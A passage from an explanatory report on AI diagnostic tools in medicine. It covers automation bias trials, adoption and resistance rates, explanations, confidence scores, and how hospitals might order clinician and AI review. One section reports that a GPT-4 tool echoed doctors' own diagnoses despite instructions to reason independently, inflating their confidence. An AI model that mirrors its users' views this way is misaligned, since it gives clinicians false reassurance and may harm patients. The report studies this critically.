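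The conditions also favoured CORA. Chanda and colleagues used only questions for which its search had met a test of sufficient evidence, fewer than half of the original collection. The options also always included the right answer, a guarantee clinicians don't have when a patient has an unexplained rash.

### Citations and wrong advice

Physicians' willingness to change their answers depended heavily on whether they thought a source supported CORA.

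| | At least one source judged supportive | No source judged supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Correct adoption rate | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Correct resistance rate | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

Physicians almost always kept a correct answer when the sources looked irrelevant, but gave it up in 15 of 23 cases when a source seemed to support CORA's wrong answer.

Physicians had good reason to pay attention to the sources. When either the physician or CORA was right, but not both, CORA was right in 84% of decisions with a supportive source and 67% of those without. But an accurate, relevant passage may not settle the question. A textbook paragraph may describe rosacea well, for example, without establishing which type a patient has. Chanda and colleagues argue that such a passage can be more dangerous than no citation, because it gives the doctor the impression of having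 checked.

The fall in resistance from 92% to 34.8% comes from comparing two small groups, and its cause is uncertain. The physicians rated the sources themselves, after seeing CORA's answer. A physician who was already unsure may have been more likely both to call a source supportive and to switch answers. To find out whether citations cause the switch, researchers would have to randomly give right and wrong answers good citations, irrelevant citations or none.

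The result still matters to hospitals that rely on references to guard against invented facts. The CORA physicians read the passages with the relevant sentences highlighted, but this safeguard failed in most cases where a wrong answer looked well supported. Doctors in a busy clinic will often not open the references at all.

### Trials of deliberately wrong advice

Good tools are seldom wrong, so researchers often plant errors to see how clinicians respond. They are studying automation bias, the tendency to follow faulty automated advice. Sánchez traces the first descriptions of this bias to aviation research. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, people follow such advice because they overlook signs that it is wrong or believe the system's judgement is better than their own.

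Dratsch and colleagues, whose results Sánchez reports, had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the product. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. An error rate of 12 in 40 is high for a screening product, so the experiment is better evidence of how readers respond to wrong suggestions than of how often they would see them.

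*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested how a systematically biased model affects clinicians' diagnoses. Between April 2022 and January 2023, 457 American hospital clinicians judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was causing patients' breathing failure. They first worked without AI, then saw predictions from a standard model in three cases and from a deliberately biased one in three others. Their accuracy was 73.0% without AI. It rose by 2.9 percentage points (95% CI 0.5–5.2) with the standard model and fell by 11.3 points (95% CI 7.2–15.5) with the biased one.

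The harm from a biased prediction was therefore about four times the benefit from a standard one. On these figures, a model biased for one patient in five would have no net benefit. The models gave disease probabilities from chest X-rays, so the exact numbers don't apply to an LLM that writes an argument for its diagnosis. But the imbalance is a reason to be wary of tools that work well on average but badly for a particular group, such as the very old.

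*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi and colleagues, reports a more recent trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Between June and August 2025, each physician had 75 minutes for six vignettes and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For half the physicians, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. About 70% of participants in each group chose to consult the model, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

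| | Unaltered advice | Errors in 3 of 6 cases | Adjusted difference (95% CI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

The differences are averages over all six cases. If both groups did equally well on the three unaltered cases, the loss on the flawed cases was about twice the average, or about 37 points for the first-choice diagnosis.

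Only part of that loss is automation bias. Some physicians followed the planted error when they would otherwise have diagnosed the case correctly. Others would have been wrong anyway and missed the correction that accurate advice would have given them. At CORA's adoption and resistance rates, missed corrections would account for about two-fifths of such a gap. Qazi and colleagues' trial shows that wrong advice is much worse than right advice, but it had no group without AI, so it can't show how much worse wrong advice is than no advice.

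### Telling influence from coincidence

A doctor who gives the same wrong diagnosis as the AI may not have followed its advice, since misleading symptoms can lead both to the same error. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) measured how often this happens by running the software out of the doctors' view in half of their test.

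In the study, 13 Spanish family physicians held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. The tool ran on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini and, when visible, listed possible diagnoses as the conversation went on. When its leading suggestion was wrong, the physician's first diagnosis matched it in 55.8% of consultations with the tool visible and 38.8% with it hidden. Only the 17-point difference could be due to the tool, and it was not statistically significant (odds ratio 2.08, 95% CI 0.89–5.19). At least one author is affiliated with the tool's manufacturer, Medsys AI, but three family physicians who did not know when the advice had been visible judged the diagnoses.

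The choice of denominator can also mislead. Physicians using CORA gave up 17 right answers after wrong advice, which is 2.3% of all their decisions but 35% of the decisions in which they were right and CORA was wrong. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports that pathologists confirmed a correct diagnosis in 82.2% of 5,264 readings with AI help and corrected an error in 9.1%. These percentages describe the overall benefit well, but they don't measure how likely a pathologist is to reject a bad suggestion, because most readings don't include one.

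A trial of GPT-5 in kidney medicine has the same weakness. *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) reports that only one of 69 initially correct responses became incorrect after a wrong suggestion. The 69 appear to be all the correct first responses, including the many for which GPT-5 was also right. The resistance rate may have been high, but readers can't calculate it from that fraction.

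The same trial suggests that doctors' first answers may be unreliable when they know help is coming. Before the advice appeared, only 25.4% of responses in the AI group included the correct diagnosis, compared with 37.2% in the group that never got advice. Randomisation should have made the groups similar, so some participants may have put less effort into an answer they expected to revise. The AI group improved by 32 points after seeing the advice but finished only 20 points above the comparison group. A hospital that measures adoption and resistance should therefore also include a group working without the tool.

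### Ignoring good advice

Clinicians also often reject correct advice. Bentegeac and colleagues found that participants corrected 85 of the 178 responses in which they had been wrong and GPT-5 right, an adoption rate of 47.8%. Participants with AI help listed the correct diagnosis in 57.5% of cases, while GPT-5 alone did so in 77.1%. Most of the gap probably comes from the 93 errors participants did not correct. Clinical officers in Kenya likewise left many of AI Consult's serious warnings unresolved.

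In the CORA study, physicians missed 61 possible corrections by rejecting good advice and lost 17 right answers by accepting bad advice. Someone who accepted every CORA answer would have scored 87.5%, about five points more than the physicians, and someone who always chose correctly between the physician's answer and CORA's would have scored 94.0%.

This doesn't mean doctors should defer to the tool. A doctor who rejects a correct suggestion leaves the patient where they would have been without AI, while one who gives up a right diagnosis makes the patient's care worse. The harm from each mistake also varies from case to case. CORA's physicians corrected 110 errors and gave up 23 right answers in total, so the benefit would disappear if giving up a right diagnosis did, on average, about five times as much harm as correcting a wrong one prevented.

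Doctors can have good reasons to doubt an LLM. *Do I Trust the AI?* (2026), a study of how physicians see LLM diagnoses, found that they were often sceptical because the model did not show how it had obtained the evidence for its conclusion. Showing this might raise adoption. But CORA's sources were associated with both higher adoption of good advice and lower resistance to bad advice, so a change that makes good advice more convincing also needs testing on bad advice.

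### Training in AI

The physicians in Qazi and colleagues' trial had 20 hours of training and still did much worse when given flawed advice, so a course of this length isn't enough protection by itself. Few hospitals will offer a longer one. The trial can't show whether untrained physicians would have done even worse, because all the participants had taken the course.

Training may do more for adoption. An earlier trial by the same group, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, involved 60 physicians who had studied AI. Those with an LLM scored 71.4% and those without one 42.6%, according to Bentegeac and colleagues. Goh and colleagues found almost no gain among untrained American doctors. Training may explain the difference, but the American doctors also had less to gain because they started from a much higher score, and neither trial assigned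 training at random.

Clinical experience seems to protect against wrong advice better than a short course does, so inexperienced doctors, who are the most likely to need a second opinion, may also be the least able to tell when it is wrong. The most experienced radiologists in the mammography experiment kept more than twice as much of their accuracy as beginners did. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a study of 20 residents who saw AI estimates of breast cancer risk, also found that more advanced radiology training was strongly protective (odds ratio 0.09), although the sample is too small for a reliable estimate.

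### Explanations

The evidence that explanations help doctors spot bad advice is mixed. Jabbour and colleagues showed half their clinicians which parts of the X-ray had influenced the model. When the model was biased, clinicians' accuracy fell by 9.1 percentage points with explanations and 11.3 without them, a difference that chance could explain (2.3 points, 95% CI −2.7 to 7.2). Anyone who understood the images could have seen the fault. Some explanations highlighted low bone density in patients over 80, which is irrelevant to the diagnosis, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

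The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons in which AI raised their accuracy on brain scans from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding similar images as explanations brought it to 88.5%, which was not a significant improvement.

Written explanations from an LLM may work differently, because a doctor can check each step of an argument. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to work on 20 cases without AI or with one of three kinds of GPT-4 output:

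| GPT-4 output | Accuracy compared with no AI | Radiologist gave GPT-4's diagnosis when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A single diagnosis with little or no explanation | +5.0 points, not significant | 25% to 31% |
| Five diagnoses, each with a short justification | +2.5 points, not significant | 63% to 80% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | +12.2 points (95% CI 5.3–19.2) | 30% |

The ranges depend on whether the explanation was also wrong. The figures for the list of five refer to the top diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of named options can look complete and discourage doctors from thinking of anything else.

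The advantage of step-by-step reasoning is less certain than it appears from the table. GPT-4's leading diagnosis was wrong in four of the 20 cases with step-by-step reasoning, five with a single diagnosis and seven with a list, so the radiologists did not face the same errors in each format. They also recorded no diagnosis before seeing the advice, and some may have reached GPT-4's wrong answer on their own. When Spitzer and colleagues kept only the cases in which the three outputs were equally right or wrong, accuracy was 94.0% with reasoning and 95.8% with a list. Reasoning still had an advantage in a separate analysis that adjusted for GPT-4's errors.

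Bokov and colleagues cite a study by Umerenkov and colleagues in which explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis even though they contained errors. They also note that an LLM's written reasoning may justify its answer after the fact and omit what led to it. A buyer should ask for results on how often clinicians follow wrong advice when it is shown in the exact format the product uses, especially if that format is a list.

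### Confidence scores and withheld advice

A warning beside doubtful advice has better experimental support. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a randomised trial in which 72 physicians with AI training assessed six vignettes with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained planted errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each recommendation, a traffic light and a score based on ratings from three LLMs of different families. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other group (95% CI 1.4–13.9).

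Testing with planted errors probably makes this remedy look more effective than it is. Other LLMs can often spot a mistake that researchers have inserted into an answer, because they had no reason to make the same mistake themselves. But a confusing case may mislead all the models at once, and the light would then be green beside a wrong diagnosis. The trial also combined the general accuracy figure with the ratings of individual cases, so we can't tell which one helped.

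A general accuracy figure can mislead when working conditions differ from the test. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* describes an experiment on chest images in which GPT-5 was 76% accurate when given radiologists' written descriptions of the images, while GPT-4o was 27% accurate when given the images themselves. The models differed as well as the inputs, but a doctor who remembered only that "ChatGPT" scored 76% would trust the weaker set-up far too much.

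The software can also withhold its advice when it is uncertain. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), clinicians made treatment decisions about patients with breathing failure. They were right 62% of the time alone, 50% with an inaccurate AI and 55% when the AI withheld its uncertain predictions. Withholding advice recovered less than half of the loss. It also led clinicians, mainly those new to AI, to miss more patients who needed treatment. They may have taken the lack of advice as a sign that nothing was wrong, so the screen should show when the software could not assess the patient.

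### Forced reflection

Designers can also add cognitive forcing functions, which are steps that make clinicians stop and think, such as asking them why the AI might be wrong before they accept its answer. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) cites earlier work in which this kind of question significantly reduced over-reliance compared with ordinary explanations. People found the most effective versions the most frustrating and cumbersome, so hurried staff would probably click through them.

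Such steps do not help consistently. *Who Does What?* (2026) refers to studies in which they may have made automation bias worse, and to physicians who tired of alerts. A controlled trial cited in *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026), a paper on auditing where clinicians' and LLMs' errors overlap, found cognitive forcing strategies ineffective at reducing biases in diagnostic reasoning.

CORA's procedure was a strict form of forced reflection, because physicians had to commit to an answer and then judge every source before they could change it. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether physicians would have resisted wrong advice less without these steps. But if they could still abandon 15 of 23 correct answers after wrong advice, a single extra click in a hospital record is unlikely to offer much protection. It would be better to ask doctors whether the source proves this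 answer for this patient, and Chanda and colleagues suggest testing an explicit check of that kind before a doctor revises an answer.

### How a more accurate tool can do harm

When a hospital replaces its tool with a more accurate one, doctors see fewer mistakes and may check less. The formula shows what can follow. Suppose that doctors diagnose 800 of 1,000 patients correctly without help, and that the hospital upgrades from a tool that is right in 700 cases to one that is right in 780. These numbers are invented:

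| | Older tool | Newer tool |
|---|---|---|
| Tool right | 700 | 780 |
| Only the tool right | 100 | 110 |
| Only the doctor right | 200 | 130 |
| Correct adoption rate | 60% | 80% |
| Correct resistance rate | 90% | 30% |
| Errors corrected | 60 | 88 |
| Right diagnoses lost | 20 | 91 |
| Doctors right with the tool | 840 | 797 |

The newer tool makes fewer errors and doctors accept more of its good advice, yet they perform slightly worse with it than with no tool. To match the older tool's gain of 40, they would need a resistance rate of at least 63% with the newer one. CORA's physicians, at 64.6%, would have been just above that threshold.

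Following wrong advice is less of a danger to average accuracy when the tool is more accurate than the doctor. Doctors who accepted all its advice would match its accuracy and so do better than they would alone. They could do worse than alone only if they accepted its wrong advice more readily than its right advice, which might happen if its errors were unusually plausible. But average accuracy counts a missed heart attack and a misnamed rash equally, so doctors who had stopped checking the tool's advice could still harm patients if its remaining errors fell on dangerous conditions.

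The formula also treats the doctor's unaided accuracy as fixed. But a doctor who expects the software to catch mistakes may take a shorter history or skip part of the examination, which leaves both the doctor and the software with less information. Both are then wrong in more cases, and in those cases the diagnosis is wrong whether the doctor accepts the software's advice or rejects it.

Resistance becomes harder to measure as a tool improves, because doctors face wrong advice less often. To estimate a resistance rate of about 65% to within ten percentage points, a study needs roughly 87 decisions in which the doctor is right and the AI is wrong. If these occur at CORA's frequency of 6.5%, the study needs more than 1,300 decisions in total, and at 2% it needs almost 4,400. Decisions by the same doctor tend to be similar, so a real study would need more. A hospital can measure resistance sooner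 by planting errors in vignettes, if it includes enough good advice to keep the tool believable and tells participants afterwards which advice was wrong.

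## Choosing who decides first and what the human reviews

Training, explanations and confidence scores only partly protect clinicians from wrong advice. A hospital can also decide when clinicians see the AI's opinion and what they may change. The five main arrangements range from the most human involvement, where the clinician makes a diagnosis before seeing the AI's, to the least, where the AI acts alone and people check a sample of its decisions afterwards.

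### The clinician commits first

The clinician examines the patient, records a diagnosis and only then opens the AI's opinion. They see the two opinions side by side and can overrule the AI. Because their first diagnosis is on record, the hospital can calculate how often they accept good advice and reject bad advice.

This arrangement takes the most clinician time, because the clinician has to think through the case and then reconsider it. It fails when a clinician who has anchored on a wrong diagnosis skims the AI's list for confirmation. It also fails if the clinician has to request the opinion, because a confident clinician won't ask for it. The opinion should therefore appear automatically for every patient in a chosen group, such as everyone admitted with breathlessness.

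### The AI's opinion comes first

When the AI goes first, the clinician reads its list of possible diagnoses before forming their own view. This can save time and bring up diseases they would not have considered. They can still overrule the AI, but they have no independent diagnosis to compare with its list, so they may anchor on its top suggestion. The hospital also has no record of what the clinician would have decided alone, so it can't tell whether the AI corrected an error or introduced one.

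Some tools, like the one Cusacovich and colleagues tested in simulated consultations, list diagnoses while the doctor is still talking to the patient. A doctor who sees a plausible diagnosis halfway through the history may not ask the questions that would point to a different one.

### Everett and colleagues' trial of both orders

Everett and colleagues compared the two orders directly between December 2024 and January 2025. They recruited 70 American doctors, 39 in training and 31 attending physicians, almost all in internal medicine. Each had an hour to work through up to six vignettes, the same ones Goh and colleagues used in their trial of GPT-4.

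The tool was GPT-4 with special instructions. It gave five possible diagnoses and seven next steps, then produced a table that compared its diagnoses with the doctor's and listed the evidence for and against each. The doctor could then question it. The 27 doctors in the AI-first group gave the tool the case at the start. The 43 doctors in the AI-second group answered using their usual resources, pasted the case and their answers into the tool, and then kept or revised those answers. Two physicians scored the results without knowing which group each came from.

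| | Average score | Gain over usual resources (95% CI) | Average time per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual resources only | 75% | | Not reported |
| AI opinion second | 82% | 6.8 points (4.0–9.6) | 688 seconds |
| AI opinion first | 85% | 9.9 points (4.7–15) | 631 seconds |
| AI alone | 87% | Not reported | Not reported |

The overall scores for the two orders did not differ significantly (3.0 points in favour of AI first, 95% CI −1.7 to 7.6). The trial was designed to detect a difference of 10 points, so it could easily have missed a smaller one. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (95% CI 1.1–16). This is suggestive, but it was one of several secondary comparisons, and the test did not account for similarities between cases completed by the same doctor.

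The 75% for usual resources came from the first answers of the doctors in the AI-second group, not from a separate group, so part of their improvement may come from looking at the case a second time. This problem is probably small, because the comparison group in Goh and colleagues' trial scored almost the same on these vignettes.

AI alone scored highest, but not significantly higher than the doctors who used it. The comparison used only 30 AI answers, five per vignette. The median score for AI alone was 89.5%, which the paper's abstract apparently rounds to 90%. Doctors in this trial came much closer to the AI's score than those in Goh and colleagues' trial. Everett and colleagues credit the redesigned tool, but their participants were also more used to generative AI. Only 8% had never used it, compared with 32% in the earlier trial.

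AI advice sometimes made decisions worse. In the AI-second group, the score for the final diagnosis and next steps fell in 12 of 146 cases, though it rose in 52. The tool also made mistakes that a careful reader could catch. In one case, it reported a fever when the vignette gave a temperature of 99.6°F, then withdrew the claim when the doctor objected.

The most useful finding for a hospital is that the AI copied the doctors. Everett and colleagues had instructed it to analyse each case independently before considering the doctor's answers, but those answers were already in the text it received. The AI's list contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of a sample of 29 AI-second cases, compared with 3% of 29 matched cases where it had not seen the doctor's answers. A second opinion that repeats the first can make a doctor more confident without adding evidence, and nearly all the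 participants said the tool had increased their confidence.

The remedy is to generate the AI's opinion from the patient's record before the doctor adds a diagnosis, and to hide that opinion until the doctor has committed to the diagnosis. With that safeguard, having the doctor decide first is the better default for serious decisions. The trial does not show that this order reduces accuracy much, and it preserves both an independent human opinion and the data needed to measure how much doctors rely on the AI. Having the AI go first makes more sense when the doctor has no idea what is wrong.

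### Warnings only when the software suspects an error

In the third arrangement, the software interrupts only when it finds a likely problem, much as AI Consult did in Kenya. The clinician spends no time on review for most patients and can dismiss any warning.

Many of the warnings will be false, as with the lung-clot warnings in the earlier example. Suppose clinicians misdiagnose 50 of 1,000 patients, and the software flags 30 of those 50 and 5% of the other 950. Clinicians will see about 78 warnings, about 48 of them false. The software will miss the other 20 errors, and a clinician who has come to treat the absence of a warning as approval may be less likely to catch them than before. A higher threshold would produce fewer false warnings but miss more errors.

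A correct flag also helps only if it speeds up or changes what happens next. In a randomised trial by Woznitza, Smith and colleagues (2026), *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*, AI moved suspicious X-rays requested by British general practitioners up the reading list, but this had no significant effect on the lung cancer pathway. Prioritisation is not quite the same as warning of an error, but the same limit applies to both. Reading an X-ray a few days sooner makes little difference if the patient then waits weeks for a scan or an appointment.

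### Drafts that a clinician approves later

In the fourth arrangement, the AI collects the information and drafts the diagnosis and plan, and a clinician reviews them when they have time. Google researchers tested it with guardrailed AMIE (g-AMIE), a version of the company's conversational system AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer). Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues describe the process in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025):

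1. The patient describes the problem in a text chat. The software asks questions but has instructions not to give the patient an individual diagnosis or treatment advice.
2. The software writes a summary, a list of possible diagnoses and a management plan for a primary care physician.
3. The physician reviews and edits this material on a screen called the clinician cockpit, and remains responsible for the decision.

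The researchers compared g-AMIE with a group of nurse practitioners and physician assistants and a group of primary care physicians, all taking histories under the same restrictions. Across 60 simulated consultations, g-AMIE took better histories, wrote better summaries and proposed better diagnoses and plans. The final decisions after physician review were also better. Review took less time than full consultations by physicians had in earlier work.

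These results probably overstate how well the software performs, as Vedadi and colleagues acknowledge. Clinicians do not normally take a history without discussing what might be wrong, and few work by text chat. The time saving comes from a comparison with another study, and the patients were actors with no illness that could get worse while they waited.

The physician can overrule any part of the draft but can't easily correct the history it is based on. If the software never asked whether the pain spread to the back, the summary may look complete without that fact. The physician also can't examine the patient. Good questioning is therefore essential. In an earlier study of 159 simulated consultations, physicians rated AMIE's history-taking favourably in 85% of cases, compared with 50% for human physicians, according to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI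 in health care?* (2026).

A fluent draft may also contain invented or altered facts. Wang and colleagues' meta-analysis found that working with LLMs improved the quality of clinical documentation, but that factual error rates remained at about 26% to 36%. The physician has to compare the draft with the conversation to catch such errors. At four minutes each, checking thirty drafts takes two hours. If the hospital allows half an hour, the physician has one minute per draft and can check little more than whether it sounds plausible.

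The Price article summarised in The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) makes the same objection to human oversight in general. It argues that rushed clinicians have little room for the careful review that current rules expect, especially in poorly funded settings. Christopher Myers, quoted in Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Rx* (2025), warns that assistive AI could place "an immense, almost superhuman, burden on physicians". A hospital that chooses later approval should budget for review time as it would for any other clinical work.

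### AI that acts alone

Regulators already let some software act without a clinician reviewing each case. The best-established example is LumineticsCore (originally IDx-DR), which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised in 2018 to check people with diabetes for damage to the retina. A staff member at an ordinary clinic photographs the patient's eyes, and the software either prompts for better pictures or gives a result. Patients who test positive are referred to an eye specialist, and those who test negative are retested in 12 months.

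In the trial behind the authorisation, Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) tested the software on 819 people in primary care. Its sensitivity for more than mild disease was 87.2%, so it missed about one affected person in eight. Its specificity was 90.7%. The miss rate is tolerable because the disease usually progresses slowly, the patient returns in a year, and a specialist examines everyone with a positive result before treatment. Many of these patients might otherwise have had no eye examination.

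No clinician reviews individual negative results, and none is in a position to overrule one unless the patient has other symptoms. Errors therefore go unnoticed unless someone looks for them. Audits have to sample the negatives, since specialists will see the positives anyway. If one negative in 100 is wrong, auditors need to check about 300 randomly chosen negatives for a 95% chance of finding at least one error. An audit can improve the service for later patients but may come too late for the person whose disease the software missed.

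Other systems act alone within limits that a clinician sets. UpDoc, which the FDA cleared in 2025, tells adults with type 2 diabetes how much insulin to take. Clinicians choose the target and the limits, and the software can withhold advice or tell the patient to seek help, according to Hindustan Times' *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors*. Doctronic's chatbot renews prescriptions in a Utah pilot project. The company also offers an "AI doctor" that discusses symptoms and suggests diagnoses, according to STAT's *Medical AI safety research must be ramped up now*.

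Diagnosing an unexplained symptom is a much broader task than renewing a prescription, and the evidence for AI doing it still comes mostly from simulations. In a 2026 study cited by Hindustan Times, the autonomous system MIRA diagnosed 87.8% of 311 cases correctly, compared with 78.1% for physicians, but it worked with simulated health records. Unlike screening for one eye disease, general diagnosis has no short list of possible errors for auditors to look for.

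### Emanuel and the Khoslas against physician review

*Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an essay published in JAMA in August 2026, argues that autonomous AI will soon give better care than doctors who use AI. Ezekiel Emanuel, a bioethicist at the University of Pennsylvania, wrote it with Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla. They claim that generative AI already rivals or outperforms doctors at taking histories, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment and managing chronic disease. They also claim that once AI is consistently better than humans at a task, a human who tries to correct its errors is likely to make the results worse.

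Two of the authors have a direct financial interest. Vinod Khosla has invested in OpenAI and in Curai Health, an online medical company, and his son Neal is Curai's chief executive. Their interest is a reason to check the argument closely, but it doesn't make the argument wrong. Curai still uses doctors for prescriptions and complicated cases, according to TecnoAndroid's *IA autonoma in medicina*, so it has not yet adopted the arrangement the essay predicts.

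The evidence that AI beats doctors is weaker than the essay's summary suggests. One study it cites, Microsoft's early comparison of MAI-DxO with doctors, exaggerated the software's lead because the doctors had no reference materials. The essay acknowledges that most of the other evidence also comes from simulations, and that doctors still matched or beat AI in a few recent studies, including some of atypical cases.

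The claim that human review makes AI worse has better support. The essay cites a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, at least 20 of them medical. Combining humans with AI improved results when the humans alone were better than the AI, but worsened them when the AI alone was better. A 2025 review of 52 clinical studies found that doctors with AI did no better than AI alone. Hindustan Times, describing what appears to be the same review, reports that clinicians with AI scored seven percentage points higher than those without it. The trial of GPT-5.4 showed the same pattern.

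The essay offers two explanations, deskilling and algorithm aversion (the tendency to reject a program's advice even after hearing that the program is more accurate). It also cites chess, where computers playing alone had overtaken the best teams of humans and computers by 2017. But a chess program has the full board position and the rules, while a diagnostic program may have no record that the patient looks grey and can't stand up.

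### When a reviewer makes the AI worse

The adoption and resistance rates show when the essay's claim holds. Compared with letting the AI decide alone, a reviewing clinician rescues cases in which only the clinician was right and spoils cases in which only the AI was right:

**change from adding a clinician = P(only clinician right) × resistance rate − P(only AI right) × (1 − adoption rate)**

In the CORA study, physicians got 31 answers right that CORA got wrong, but got 67 wrong that CORA got right, so they had 36 fewer right answers than CORA alone. This supports Emanuel and the Khoslas.

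The loss is avoidable, however. The physicians would have matched CORA's accuracy if they had accepted 36 more of its correct suggestions and resisted its errors just as well. The sum also gives every error equal weight. If correcting one of CORA's errors had prevented a little more than twice as much harm as rejecting one of its correct suggestions caused, the physicians' involvement would have been worthwhile despite the lower accuracy.

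Vignettes also leave out the clinician's main advantage, because the clinician and the AI read the same text. In a clinic, the clinician can notice a weak pulse, phone a relative or doubt what the patient said, which raises the share of cases in which only the clinician is right. But a clinician with 30 drafts to approve may do none of these things. Finding out whether review helps in a real service requires randomly assigning patients to AI decisions with or without review, starting with low-risk tasks.

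In a follow-up essay, *Medicine Needs to Get Serious About AI*, Khosla accepts that having doctors enhance their work with AI may be a good way to deliver medicine, but he calls for experiments with models of care that put AI in control.

### The AMA's defence of physician oversight

The American Medical Association (AMA), which represents doctors, takes the opposite position. In June 2026 it adopted policies under which AI should assist physicians and not make decisions autonomously. The AMA's framework *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (2026), released in August, makes doctors responsible for weighing competing risks, considering the patient's preferences and stepping in when technology fails a particular patient.

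The AMA has an interest too, because its members' income and authority depend on how much work doctors keep. Its framework cites no trial showing that physician review reduces AI errors. Its best argument concerns decisions that accuracy alone can't settle, such as whether a frail patient would accept the risks of an operation. That is a reason for a doctor to discuss the decision with the patient, but not to check every eye photograph. Even that discussion may not always need a specialist. Prasad, an oncologist, argues that a nurse or a general doctor could provide much of the human contact in cancer care.

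John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, has stronger objections about the evidence. According to TecnoAndroid, he says that many of the studies in the JAMA essay were unblinded simulations and that not all of them support its conclusion. He also cites research in which most patients failed to communicate effectively with LLMs. Emanuel replies that ChatGPT is less than four years old and that the forecast is about the next four years. His reply is a fair defence of a forecast, but it doesn't justify removing doctors from hospitals now.

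In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, Ranji urges caution based on decades of research on improving care quality. That research distinguishes what clinicians do from what happens to patients. The distinction mattered in the Kenyan trial of AI Consult, where better-rated decisions did not clearly lead to better health.

The AMA's position has since become more flexible. Kallur's *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework* summarises guidance of 13 October 2026 for AI that performs clinical functions. Under the guidance, AI should gain authority through evidence and keep it through demonstrated performance, and the amount of oversight can change with the evidence and the risk. This leaves room for software to act alone on some tasks. Much of the remaining disagreement is about how much evidence should come first and who should judge it.

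### A patient with suspected aortic dissection

Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) quotes Whyte asking whether anyone with chest pain would want an LLM to treat them in an emergency department. Aortic dissection is a good test of his example. In this condition, a tear in the inner wall of the body's main artery lets blood force the layers of the wall apart. It can kill within hours and can resemble a heart attack, but the anti-clotting drugs doctors give for a heart attack can make the bleeding worse.

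In a hypothetical case, a 58-year-old man has sudden, severe chest pain that has spread to his back. His heart tracing is slightly abnormal. The emergency doctor diagnoses a heart attack and is about to order a drug that prevents clotting.

If the doctor commits first, they enter this diagnosis, and the software then shows an opinion already generated from the record. Dissection is second on its list, with advice to compare the blood pressure in both arms and consider an urgent scan of the aorta. The doctor takes the readings, finds a large difference and orders the scan before giving the drug. The review adds a minute or two and can still change the treatment.

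This could fail if the notes don't mention the back pain, or if the doctor dismisses the suggestion because heart attacks are far more common. If the software had read the doctor's diagnosis first, it might have repeated it. The hospital could reduce the danger by letting the doctor add to the AI's list freely but requiring a specific reason to dismiss a condition that could kill within hours. That would lead to more scans, some of them unnecessary, so the hospital should count them.

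Suppose the same man describes his pain to a chatbot, and a clinician approves its draft later. The chatbot asks good questions and lists dissection as a possible diagnosis, but the draft waits 40 minutes in a queue. Nobody has measured his blood pressure in both arms, and the physician who opens the draft is not with him. Even a perfect diagnosis would arrive too late to be safe. Later approval is acceptable only if the software ends the interview at the first sign of an emergency and calls for help immediately.

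Whyte is therefore right about chest pain, even if doctors are no better at listing its causes, because someone has to examine the patient, order the scan and act within minutes. The case for a doctor at every step is much weaker for a stable rash or an annual eye test, which don't need such an urgent response.

Trials have so far compared only some of these arrangements, so matching them to patients remains partly a matter of judgement.

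| Arrangement | Risk if the diagnosis is wrong | Can the error be reversed? | Time available | Suitable example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician commits first, then sees the AI's opinion | High | Often not | Minutes to hours, with the clinician beside the patient | Severe chest pain |
| AI's opinion comes first | Moderate to high | Usually, if tests confirm the diagnosis before treatment | Days | A long, puzzling illness with no leading diagnosis |
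| AI warns only when it suspects an error | Usually low, occasionally high | Usually, if the patient can return quickly | A short visit | Ordinary primary care |
| AI drafts, clinician approves later | Low to moderate | Yes, if nothing happens before approval | Hours to days | A stable rash |
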